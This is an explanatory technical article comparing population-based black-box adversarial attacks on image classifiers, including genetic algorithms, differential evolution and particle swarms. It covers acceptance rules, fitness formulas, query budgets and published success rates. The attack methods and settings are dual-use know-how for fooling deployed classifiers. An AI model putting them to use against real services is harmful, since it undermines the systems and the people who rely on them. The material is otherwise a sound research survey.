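# Acceptance criteria and query budgets in population-based black-box attacks on classifiers

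## Attacking a classifier by queries alone

In a black-box adversarial attack, an attacker tries to make a classifier err by changing an input slightly. The attacker can submit any input and see the classifier's answer, but has no access to the network's weights, architecture or training data. Each input submitted and answer received make one query. Population-based attacks hold several altered versions of the input at the same time, compare the classifier's answers and carry some of the versions forward. These attacks differ mainly in how they choose which versions to carry forward. Commercial classifiers often charge for queries or limit their rate, so a poor choice that leads to more queries can make an attack more expensive or slower.

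### What the attacker sees and may change

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, usually an image, and returns a score for each of K classes. In most work on these attacks, the scores are probabilities, so they are nonnegative and sum to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that stays close to x but gets a different label. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) shows a photograph that the image network Inception-v3 labels "goose" with probability 99.9%. After each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is changed by at most 0.05, the network labels the photograph "park bench". The probability of "park bench" is only 18.9%, but every other class has a lower probability.

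The founding studies required that a person not notice the change to an image. No program can check that, so attackers instead choose a way to measure the change and set a limit, ε, on its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The ℓ0 measure counts the altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) set that count to one in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*.

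These measures cannot be converted into one another. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 values, and shifting every one of them by 0.05 gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 26. Turning a single black pixel white gives a length of only about 1.7, but it exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 by a factor of twenty. A query count therefore means little unless the measure and limit are also given.

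Attackers also differ in what they want. Let y be the true label and t a label that the attacker picks in advance. Provided that x′ respects the perturbation limit, an untargeted attack succeeds when

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y$$

and a targeted attack succeeds when

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') = t.$$

If the attacker wants "park bench" and gets "swan", another wrong class, the attack has met the untargeted goal but not the targeted one. The margin expresses either goal as a single number, which is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. In a targeted attack, the margin is the target class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. In an untargeted attack, it is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score.

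The information a query returns matters as much as the goal. In a score-based attack the attacker sees the class scores, while in a label-only attack, which much of the literature calls decision-based, the attacker sees only the predicted label. Scores shift a little with almost every change to the image, so the attacker can tell which of two versions is slightly better long before either succeeds. With only the label, the attacker sees no change until the image crosses into another class.

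In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how many more queries their attacks needed when they saw less of the classifier's output. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. The label-only attack replaced the missing score with a measure of how often the target label came up among random neighbours of each altered image, so grading one image took many queries.

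Newer black-box attacks need far fewer queries, typically under 1,000 according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. NIST cites only one reference for this figure, on a label-only attack that uses Bayesian optimisation (a method that fits a statistical model to past answers to choose the next query), and does not separate targeted from untargeted attacks.

### One loop, three decisions

Population attacks repeatedly make, query and compare candidates, which are altered versions of the original input. Each round is a generation. The candidates held at one time form the population, and N is their number. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), for example, uses a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks, with N = 6 in its smaller experiments.

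1. Create N candidates. GenAttack does so by adding random noise to every value of the original, within the perturbation limit.
2. Query each candidate, at a cost of N queries.
3. Compute each candidate's fitness, the number that ranks it. In GenAttack it rises with the probability of the target class.
4. Apply the acceptance rule, which decides which candidates survive, breed or otherwise influence the next generation.
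5. Vary the survivors. GenAttack mixes the values of two parents, adds noise to some of them and clips the child back inside the perturbation limit.
6. Return to step 2 with the new candidates.

These steps don't determine when the attacker has succeeded or when to give up. The acceptance rule only compares candidates with one another, although papers often treat success and stopping as part of it. The success test checks whether a single candidate satisfies the formula for the attacker's goal. The stopping rule ends the search when the attack succeeds, reaches a fitness threshold or exhausts its query budget (the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one input). By the usual convention, which *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) states explicitly, an attack that uses up its budget without success counts as a failure.

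In the one-pixel attack, the tests for accepting a candidate, stopping the search and judging success can give different results. Su and colleagues keep 400 candidates, each specifying a pixel and a colour. Every generation produces 400 children, and a child replaces its own parent if it is fitter. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a candidate is fitter if it gives the true class a lower probability. The search stops when that probability falls below 5% or after 100 generations, whichever comes first. Su and colleagues then compare the true class with the strongest other class to determine whether the attack succeeded.

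Suppose a parent and its child get these answers:

| Candidate | True class | Strongest other class | Passes the success test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.35 | 0.45 | yes |
| Child | 0.30 | 0.25 | no |

The parent is already an adversarial example, but the acceptance rule discards it and keeps the child because the child has a lower true-class probability. The child is not adversarial, because the probability removed from the true class is spread over several other classes, and none of them exceeds the true class. Neither candidate's true-class probability is below 5%, so the search continues. If this happens in the third generation, the attacker may run another 97 generations of 400 queries each, or 38,800 more queries.

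The early-stopping thresholds also don't match the success test. For targeted attacks on a smaller set of images, Su and colleagues stop when the target class passes 50%. A class above 50% must rank first, but a class can rank first with much less, as the park bench did with 18.9%. The other threshold is a true class below 5%. Such a class almost certainly doesn't rank first, though among a thousand classes it still could if at least twenty others had slightly lower probabilities.

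The problem disappears if the same number is used for all three decisions. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026), a study of how to protect classifiers from score-based attacks, describes the standard attack with a single candidate. The attacker makes a variation, keeps it if the margin improves, and stops once the margin shows success or the budget runs out. No accepted step can therefore undo a success. (The paper computes the margin with the opposite sign, so its attacker drives the margin below zero.)

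### Why queries are scarce

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute a gradient: for every value in the image, how fast the score would change if that value moved. The gradient gives the direction in which to alter the image. Without the weights, the attacker can still measure it by nudging one value up, then down, and comparing the answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, whose title abbreviates "zeroth order optimization", or optimisation from function values alone, used the finite-difference formula

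$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here F is the attacker's objective, computed from the scores, e_i picks out the i-th value of the image, and h is a small step, 0.0001 in the experiments. Each value takes two queries. Inception-v3 accepts images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so one full gradient estimate takes 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries. A targeted attack can need hundreds of steps, each with a new gradient estimate.

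At ten milliseconds per query, a single estimate takes about an hour and a half. Ilyas and colleagues report that one commercial image filter cost 2.40 US dollars per thousand queries in 2018, so the same estimate would have cost nearly 1,300 dollars.

To save queries, ZOO, the attack by Chen and colleagues, picks pixel values at random, estimates the slope for 128 of them at a time and updates only those. On large images it also begins with a coarse perturbation, for instance 32 by 32 pixels, which it stretches to full size. Even so, when Alzantot and colleagues ran the published ZOO code on Inception-v3 with targeted goals, it succeeded on only 18% of 100 images, at a median of 2,611,456 queries per success. Their own GenAttack succeeded on all of them, at a median of 11,081. They were comparing a rival's method with their own and may have run it with poor settings, but that probably doesn't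 explain all of a more than two hundredfold gap.

Query counts have kept falling. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 2,064,798 queries for a targeted attack with ZOO. Roith and colleagues report a median of 310 for their best method, at a comparable ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 but on a different network.

Queries are still limited, even though attacks now need fewer of them. Slow responses and rate limits constrain attacks on deployed systems, and some defences search the query history for signs of an attack. Fu and colleagues point out that such detection caps the number of queries and pushes attackers to use fewer, even if the attack takes longer.

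An attack that maintains a population gets fewer generations from a limited query budget. Roith and colleagues allow 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10. If every candidate takes a fresh query in every generation, that budget allows 200 generations of 50 candidates, or 1,666 generations of six. An attack that tests one new candidate at a time can make 10,000 attempts.

### Rival views of what to keep

Most candidates in any generation are worse than the best one, but evaluating them still uses queries. The competing acceptance rules can be read as differing on what the attacker should gain from those queries.

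Alzantot and colleagues choose parents at random, using a softmax over the fitness values to make fitter candidates more likely to be chosen. The hope is that two good parents will have different useful changes and that their child will inherit both. They also use elitism, which means carrying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. Weak candidates mostly drop out, so the queries used to evaluate them do little more than identify which ones to discard.

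Su and colleagues compare each new candidate only with its own parent. A mediocre candidate therefore stays in the population until its own child beats it, even if the other candidates are far better. This preserves variety, which they expect to keep the search from settling too early on a poor solution. They consider this especially useful when the attacker may alter only one pixel. However, the attacker keeps using queries on candidates that may never catch up.

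An attack need not keep any individual candidate. Ilyas and colleagues scatter their population around a single current image, weight each random step by its score, and average the weighted steps into one direction of movement. A step with a bad score can be as useful as one with a good score, since it shows which direction to avoid. The consensus methods that Roith and colleagues study instead average the candidates' positions, giving much more weight to the better candidates. Averaging makes more sense when the scores around the current image slope consistently in some direction than when the nearby successes lie in scattered pockets.

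The remaining view is that the attacker should keep only one candidate, as in the loop Fu and colleagues describe. Evolution-strategy researchers call the simplest version the (1+1) strategy, in which one parent produces one child and the better of the two becomes the next parent. The attacker uses no queries to maintain a population and can build on each improvement in the next attempt. But if no small variation improves the candidate, the attacker has no other candidate to continue from.

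## Genetic algorithms: breeding from the fittest candidates

In a genetic algorithm, candidates with better scores are likely to have more offspring. Supporters of the method expect a varied population to explore several regions of the space of possible changes at once. A candidate ranked third may lie in a region where the target class is easier to reach, or it may contain a useful change to one corner of the image that the leader lacks. The attacker should therefore let weaker candidates breed, but less often than stronger ones.

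A genetic attack compares scores without estimating a gradient, so, as Alzantot and colleagues argue, it still works against defences that hide or distort gradients. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, add that the method is easy to run in parallel. The attacker can query a whole generation at once, which saves time but not queries.

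### One generation of GenAttack

GenAttack starts from noisy copies of the original image. In the paper, the noise changes every value by up to ε, the ℓ∞ limit. The code that Alzantot and colleagues released changes each value only with the mutation probability, which is 0.1 in their suggested ImageNet settings, so about nine values in ten start out unchanged.

The attacker then queries the candidates and computes the fitness of each:

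$$F(x') = \log f_t(x') - \log \sum_{c \neq t} f_c(x').$$

The candidate with the highest fitness is the elite. If the classifier gives it the target label, the attack ends. Otherwise the elite goes unchanged into the next generation.

The released code applies the success test to every candidate, which is safer than testing only the elite. Suppose the elite scores 0.40 for the target class but 0.45 for another class, while a lower-ranked candidate scores 0.30 for the target and at most 0.25 for any other class. The lower-ranked candidate has already succeeded, but a test of the elite alone would miss it.

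Children fill the other N − 1 places. For each child the attacker draws two parents independently, choosing candidate i with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(F_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(F_j/\tau)}.$$

This is the softmax function with temperature τ. As τ falls, the candidates' chances go from nearly equal to concentrated on the fittest. The child takes each colour value from either parent at random, with a bias meant to favour the fitter one.

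Next, mutation adds extra noise to each value of the child with probability ρ, up to a fraction α of the limit ε. Alzantot and colleagues set ρ to 0.05 and α to 1 in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Finally, the attacker clips any value that has moved further than ε from the original.

Noise from successive mutations can add up if an attack doesn't bring the total change back inside the perturbation limit, ε. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), a reimplementation of GenAttack, keeps mutated images within the valid range of pixel values but omits this step, so its candidates can exceed the limit.

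### What the fitness formula changes

GenAttack's fitness formula seems to use more of the classifier's answer than the target's probability alone. Alzantot and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing it: they found it more efficient to reward a fall in the other classes as well as a rise in the target. But the probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose. With p_t for the target's probability, the formula becomes

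$$F = \log p_t - \log(1 - p_t) = \log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t},$$

which is the log-odds of the target class. The log-odds rise whenever p_t rises. Ranking candidates by F therefore gives exactly the same order as ranking them by p_t, and the same elite.

The formula does change how often each candidate breeds, because softmax depends on the gaps between fitness values, not just their order. For example, three candidates with target probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 have the following chances of being the parent in any one draw.

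| Target probability | Fitness p_t, τ = 1 | Log-odds, τ = 1 | Log-odds, τ = 0.3 | Log-odds, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.002 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.04 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.96 | above 0.9999 |

The choice between raw probabilities and log-odds matters most early in a search, when the target's probability is tiny. Suppose two candidates give the target probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. At temperature 1, softmax on the raw probabilities selects them almost equally often, while softmax on the log-odds selects the second about ten times as often as the first.

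Huawei replaced the log-odds with the target class's probability minus the sum of the other classes' probabilities, which equals 2p_t − 1. The ranking is again unchanged. At the default temperature of 0.3, the three candidates in the table would have breeding shares of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.71. But the candidates with target probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 would again breed almost equally often, so early progress would have little influence on which candidates breed.

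Lowering the temperature weakens the original argument for breeding, because both parents are more often the same candidate. At the released code's default temperature of 0.3, the leader in the table is both parents of a child about 92% of the time. Crossing an image with itself returns the same image, so nearly every child is the leader with some mutations. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the instructions Alzantot and colleagues published with the code set the temperature to 0.1 and the population to four, compared with six in the paper. With these settings, if one candidate is well ahead, the algorithm effectively keeps a single parent and tries three mutations of it per generation.

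Weaker candidates have a substantial chance of being selected as parents only when the scores are close. With target probabilities of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, the selection probabilities at temperature 0.3 are 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. GenAttack can therefore switch between breeding from a population and improving one candidate, depending on how far the best candidate is ahead of the others.

### The crossover formula

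For the bias in crossover, Alzantot and colleagues print this formula for the probability that a value comes from the first parent:

$$p = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}.$$

When both parents' log-odds are negative, having each parent supply values in proportion to its log-odds favors the less fit parent, which is the opposite of the intended effect. If the first parent has log-odds of −2 and the second −6, the first is much fitter but supplies only −2/−8, or a quarter, of the values.

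In an ordinary search, the printed formula always favours the weaker parent unless the two are equally fit. Log-odds are positive only when the target's probability exceeds 0.5, and by then the target ranks first and the attack has ended, so no fitness value is positive when breeding takes place. If one fitness is positive and the other negative, the formula doesn't give a valid probability. For example, fitnesses of 1 and −3 produce −0.5. Mixed signs occur only if the search continues after a candidate has passed the usual success test, as can happen in the experiment with a randomised defence, where an image had to receive the target label three times in a row.

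The code that Alzantot and colleagues released divides the parents' softmax probabilities instead of their raw fitnesses:

$$p = \frac{P_1}{P_1 + P_2} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(F_1 - F_2)/\tau)}.$$

This always lies between 0 and 1 and always favours the fitter parent. For log-odds of −2 and −6, the child takes 98% of its values from the fitter parent at temperature 1, and almost all of them at 0.3. Huawei also used the softmax probabilities. The printed formula is probably an error in the write-up, and the code is the better guide to what the experiments ran.

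Even with the right formula, crossover does not automatically improve fitness. If the changes are small enough that fitness responds to them roughly linearly, a child's expected fitness before mutation is a weighted average of its parents' fitnesses, because each value comes from one parent or the other. The average child is therefore no fitter than its fitter parent. Any gain has to come from children that happen to inherit a better mix than average, from mutation, or from changes that work better together than separately. The attacker has to query the weaker children too to find the good ones.

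### GenAttack against ZOO

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack in 2018 on the networks that Chen and colleagues had used for ZOO, their gradient-estimating attack. They chose 1,000 correctly classified test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, and gave every image a random target class. They set GenAttack's ℓ∞ limits at 0.30 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two datasets to match the average change in ZOO's successful attacks. GenAttack's query budget per image was 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a million on ImageNet. They also attacked a version of Inception-v3 trained partly on adversarial examples made against other networks.

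| Classifier | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 6% | 3,584,623 | 95% | 21,966 |

The medians cover only successful attacks. This makes ZOO look better on ImageNet, since its median leaves out the 82 images on which it failed. On the other hand, the two attacks had different objectives: ZOO was designed to keep the Euclidean length of the change small, while GenAttack accepts any change within the ℓ∞ limit. Matching the average ℓ∞ change doesn't remove that difference.

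Breeding accounts for only part of the gap between GenAttack and ZOO. On ImageNet, GenAttack evolves a coarse 96-by-96 perturbation and stretches it to full size, which leaves about a tenth as many values to search. It also makes mutations rarer and smaller when progress stalls. Without these two measures, its median on Inception-v3 was 97,493 queries, about 27 times fewer than ZOO needed, even though ZOO has its own coarse-to-fine method. The two measures reduced the median by a further factor of nearly nine.

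GenAttack's advantage is much smaller against a stronger rival, the averaging attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which doesn't breed candidates. Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 14,737 queries for that attack on Inception-v3, a third more than GenAttack needed. Ilyas and colleagues report 11,550 at the same limit, only 4% more than GenAttack. ZOO therefore probably does poorly more because it measures pixels one at a time than because it lacks a breeding population. GenAttack's median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10 is more than twice the 310 later reported for Roith and colleagues' best method, though the networks differ.

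GenAttack's strongest results are against defences that process an image before classifying it. One such defence rounds colours to fewer levels, which usually erases ZOO's tiny test changes, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero. GenAttack's mutations are large enough to move a pixel to another level. On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues report 95% success for GenAttack against this defence, with a median of 16,301 queries, and 8% for ZOO. Against JPEG compression, with a looser limit of 0.15, GenAttack succeeded on 89% of images and ZOO on none. These results support searching with larger steps and comparing scores, but an attacker could also do that with a single candidate.

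### QuEry Attack and tournament selection

QuEry Attack, the method of Lapid and colleagues, applies genetic search to untargeted attacks. It minimises

$$F(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x') + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_2,$$

where y is the true class and λ is 1. The scores f are logits, the raw numbers that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. The first two terms are the untargeted margin with its sign reversed. The last term is a penalty on the Euclidean length of the change. Lapid and colleagues added it because most of their adversarial images lay at the very edge of the ℓ∞ limit, and they preferred images closer to the original.

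The penalty can work against the search for an error. If a child improves the margin by 0.5 but makes the change longer by 0.6, it ranks below its parent. The penalty also grows with the size of the image. Moving every value by 6/255 gives a change of length 12 on a 299 by 299 colour image, but only 1.3 on a 32 by 32 one. The attack succeeds when any candidate receives a wrong label, regardless of the penalty.

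QuEry Attack selects parents by tournament instead of softmax. The attacker picks 25 of the 70 candidates at random, and the fittest becomes a parent. Only rank matters in a tournament, so using p_t or its log-odds would make no difference, and there is no temperature to set. Selection is still severe. If the 25 are drawn without repeats, the best candidate wins 36% of tournaments and the best five together win 90%. The worst 24 can never win, because any group of 25 must include a better one, so the principle that every candidate should keep some chance of breeding doesn't strictly hold here.

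In crossover, each pair of parents swaps a continuous run of pixels to produce two children. One unmutated child and a mutated copy of each child enter the next generation. Three candidates from each of the 23 pairs, plus the elite, bring the population back to 70. Mutation pushes every pixel in a randomly placed square to the perturbation limit, in one direction per colour channel. The square covers about 10% of the image at first and shrinks as the number of queries grows. The first generation consists of images overlaid with thin vertical stripes at the limit. The squares and stripes come from Square Attack, a random search that keeps only one candidate.

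Lapid and colleagues tested the attack on 200 images per dataset. They allowed 42,000 queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (600 generations of 70 queries each) and 84,000 on ImageNet (1,200 generations). The results below compare the attack with Square Attack at the tightest limit, 6/255.

| Images and network | QuEry Attack: success | QuEry Attack: median queries | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: median queries |
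|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 91.0% | 428 | 95.5% | 776 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 565 | 87.0% | 449 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 95.5% | 741 | 88.5% | 890 |

QuEry Attack does better in most rows, but on ImageNet the differences are small. On CIFAR-10 it succeeds more often on two of the three networks and less often on the third. Lapid and colleagues also list a particle-swarm attack, but because of technical difficulties they could run it only on the networks it was written for. They copied those results into the rows for the other networks, so most of the comparison with it is between attacks on different networks.

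At looser limits, there is almost no evidence that breeding helps. With a limit of 24/255 on ImageNet, the median successful attack took one query, because the first striped image fooled the network. Breeding can't begin until the attacker has queried the first 70 candidates. QuEry Attack's median was below 70 in 18 of the 26 combinations of dataset, network and limit, so a typical successful attack there ended before any selection, crossover or mutation. Lapid and colleagues remark on how powerful the stripes are.

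QuEry Attack ran for more generations when the network was harder to fool. On an ImageNet network trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on 93.5% of images at 6/255, with a median of 1,187 queries, or about 17 generations. Lapid and colleagues give no result for Square Attack on that network, so it is unknown whether keeping a single candidate would have taken fewer queries.

### Breeding images instead of perturbations

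*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) applies the same operators to a different kind of candidate. It uses the generator from a generative adversarial network, which is trained to turn a list of random numbers and a class label into a realistic image. The attacker evolves these lists and queries the classifier with the images generated from them. Each list is a point in the generator's latent space and has 100 numbers for MNIST or 80 for CIFAR-10, far fewer than the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

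This attack has no original image and no perturbation limit. It succeeds when the classifier labels the generated image as anything other than k, the class the attacker set the generator to draw. The algorithm selects parents in tournaments of three, swaps sections of their lists to produce children, and randomly mutates the children. Parents and children then compete for places in the next generation. The best settings used populations of 50 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, both for 400 generations.

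Nesmachnow and Toutouh tried two fitness functions. The first is 1 minus the highest probability in the classifier's answer, so it rewards low confidence in any class. The second also takes account of the intended class:

$$F_2 = 1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}) + 1 - p_k,$$

where p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the two highest probabilities. It favours a near-tie at the top and a low probability for class k.

Neither function ranks every success above every failure. Suppose the classifier gives the intended class 0.51 and another class 0.49. The label is correct, so the attack has failed, but F₂ is 1.47. If the classifier instead gives a wrong class 0.99 and the intended class 0.01, the attack has succeeded by a wide margin, but F₂ is 1.03 − 0.02 = 1.01. The failed candidate is therefore more likely to win a tournament.

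On MNIST, 24% of the generated images fooled the classifier with the first function and 35% with the second. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 58% and 75%. These are percentages of all images generated during the search, whereas GenAttack's 96.5% on CIFAR-10 is the percentage of original images for which the attack found at least one adversarial version. Once a search has found one successful list, it can keep producing close variants that add to the total. The 75% is therefore not a success rate per original image and can't be compared with GenAttack's 96.5%.

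Without an original image, the label is also less certain. If the generator produces an "airplane" that looks like a bird, the classifier may be right to call it a bird. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could recognise all the images, but on CIFAR-10 the second function alone produced nearly three million successful images, too many for anyone to inspect individually.

They also compared the genetic algorithm with a local search that mutates one list at a time and restarts after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. Both methods searched the same space with the same mutation operator, the second fitness function and the same number of evaluations. The genetic algorithm found 523,273 fooling images on MNIST against 410,017 for local search (28% more), and 2,990,348 against 2,193,465 on CIFAR-10 (36% more). It led for every class in both datasets. Because the two methods were so closely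 matched, this is better evidence for using a population than the comparison with ZOO. But these are totals over long searches, and an attacker who needs only one fooling image would want to know how many queries each method took to find its first.

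## Differential evolution and particle swarms: each candidate competes with its own predecessor

In a genetic algorithm, a candidate that does well early can fill the population with near-copies of itself. If that candidate is near a poor local optimum, the attacker has no candidates left in other regions from which to continue the search. Differential evolution, which the one-pixel attack uses, slows this process because each child can replace only its own parent. Particle swarms similarly replace a candidate's stored best position only when that same candidate finds a better one.

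Variety among candidates matters most if the successful changes lie in scattered pockets, as successful one-pixel changes seem to. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, took pixel changes that had already fooled a network and repeated each one elsewhere in the same image. The change still worked about a third of the time on one of the eight neighbouring pixels, but only 3% to 5% of the time on a pixel picked at random. A candidate close to a weak spot is therefore worth refining. But any given colour change fails on most pixels, so the attacker has a reason to keep candidates in several places at first.

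### One generation of the one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues describe each candidate by five numbers: the column and row of one pixel, and the red, green and blue values of its new colour. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixel positions, and each can take nearly 16.8 million colours.

To make a child for place i, the attacker picks three different members of the population at random and combines them:

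$$x_i' = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3}), \qquad F = 0.5.$$

The child starts from the first member and moves by half the difference between the other two. Early on, the candidates are far apart, so the steps are long. As the candidates gather in one region, the steps shrink without any schedule.

Su and colleagues call this the usual formula but print a plus sign where the standard version has a minus. With a plus, three identical candidates at column 10, row 20 would produce a child at column 20, row 40, which is outside the image. The population could never converge on a pixel, so the plus is almost certainly a misprint.

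Suppose a targeted attack has four candidates, A to D, and ranks them by the target class's probability. The child for place D starts from C and adds half the difference between B and A:

$$(24, 6, 60, 180, 90) + 0.5\,[(14, 16, 120, 100, 40) - (10, 20, 200, 80, 60)] = (26, 4, 20, 190, 80).$$

The attacker makes the other three children in the same way and queries all four. The table gives each candidate's column and row, with invented probabilities.

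| Place | Parent | Child | One-to-one rule keeps | "Best four overall" keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 20), 0.30 | (12, 14), 0.34 | child | both |
| B | (14, 16), 0.24 | (12, 22), 0.28 | child | both |
| C | (24, 6), 0.05 | (26, 12), 0.04 | parent | neither |
| D | (28, 10), 0.02 | (26, 4), 0.10 | child | neither |

If the best four of all eight survive, every survivor lies between columns 10 and 14, and the search loses the right-hand side of the image. The one-to-one rule keeps two candidates on each side, but to do so it discards candidates with 0.30 and 0.24 while keeping one with 0.05. This helps only if the right-hand side contains a successful attack that the left-hand side lacks. Both rules keep the best candidate found so far, so one-to-one replacement needs no separate elitism.

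Nesmachnow and Toutouh let parents and children compete together for places, partly to maintain diversity. Su and colleagues give the same reason for having each child compete only with its own parent. In this example, only the one-to-one rule preserves any variety in position.

"Parent" is a loose word here, because nothing in D's child comes from D. Su and colleagues leave out crossover, the step in which standard differential evolution copies some of the parent's numbers into the child. Each child competes with the candidate in the same place in the list, so a child built from a leader can land in any place and replace a weak candidate there.

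Takeover is slower than in a genetic algorithm but still possible. The attacker picks each child's starting member without regard to its score, so the leader is picked for only one child per generation on average. In QuEry Attack, by comparison, the leader wins 36% of the tournaments that choose parents.

### Why the success rate fell on the original images

With 400 candidates and at most 100 generations, the attack can spend about 40,000 queries on an image. Su and colleagues first ran it on 500 images per network from a version of CIFAR-10 hosted by Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. They later attacked images from the original test set. These are the untargeted success rates:

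| Network | Kaggle images | Original images |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The Kaggle set includes rotated, clipped and blurred images, and some with random bad pixels. Su and colleagues also included Kaggle images that the networks already misclassified, but attacked only correctly classified images from the original set. This difference in selection can't explain most of the gap. The all-convolutional network misclassified about 13% of the Kaggle images. Even if all of those counted as successes, the attack fooled about 64% of the rest, nearly three times the rate on the original images.

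The method of counting successes doesn't explain it either. On the Kaggle images, an untargeted attack counted as a success if at least one of nine targeted attacks had worked. On the original images, Su and colleagues used both this method and a direct untargeted attack, and the success rates for the all-convolutional network were 22.67% and 22.60%, respectively.

A smaller budget may explain part of the gap. For the targeted attacks on the original images, Su and colleagues cut the population to 300 and the limit to 50 generations, or about 15,000 queries. Their successful attacks on the Kaggle images had used an average of 16,000 queries against the all-convolutional network and 20,000 against VGG16. They also made small changes to two of the networks. But most of the gap probably comes from the images. The networks classify the original images more accurately and confidently, so changing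 one pixel has to shift the scores further.

The success rate also depends heavily on the network. Vargas and Su used the same settings on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting only those the network had classified correctly. The attack fooled ResNet, a deep modern network, on 33% of them and LeNet, a much older and smaller one, on 59%. On ImageNet, whose images have about 50 times as many pixels, Su and colleagues fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of 150 images without raising the budget.

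### Particle swarms remember their best positions

A candidate in a particle swarm, called a particle, moves in every generation whether or not the move improves its score. The acceptance rule governs only what the swarm remembers. Each particle has a personal best, the best position it has visited, and the whole swarm shares a global best. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, give the standard update as

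$$v_i(t+1) = w\,v_i(t) + c_1 r_1\,(p_g - x_i(t)) + c_2 r_2\,(p_i - x_i(t)),$$

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + v_i(t+1).$$

Here x_i is the particle's position, v_i is its velocity, p_g is the global best, and p_i is the personal best. The weight w sets how far the particle continues in its old direction, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pulls toward the two bests, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

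Suppose a particle's fitness goes from 0.20 to 0.35 and then to 0.15. The particle is now at the position that scored 0.15, but its personal best is still the one that scored 0.35, which keeps pulling it back. Differential evolution would have rejected the last move, but because the swarm allows it, the swarm can cross a poor region to reach a better one.

The global best weakens the case for local competition because it pulls every particle toward the same point. AdversarialPSO, an attack that Mosli and colleagues based on this method, weights the global best four times as heavily as the personal best for CIFAR-10. They found that the swarm did better overall when they started with more weight on the personal bests and gradually shifted it to the global best. This fits the view that variety is most useful early in a search.

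Unlike the textbook method, AdversarialPSO uses only the sign of the velocity for each value in the image and moves a random fraction of a fixed step in that direction. After five generations without improvement, it doubles both the step and the perturbation limit, so the ℓ∞ limit, which starts at 0.05 on CIFAR-10, can grow during the attack. An untargeted attack stops after 20 generations without improvement. After a success, it uses further queries to shrink the perturbation.

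Mosli and colleagues used 10 particles on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. They also ran GenAttack's published code, with a cap of 30,000 queries on ImageNet. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Dataset | AdversarialPSO, untargeted | AdversarialPSO, targeted | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3%, 593 | 72.57%, 1,882 | 94.45%, 1,801 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6%, 1,224 | 71.97%, 6,512 | 98.09%, 1,360 |
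| ImageNet | 82.0%, 2,833 | not reported | 74.66%, 8,590 |

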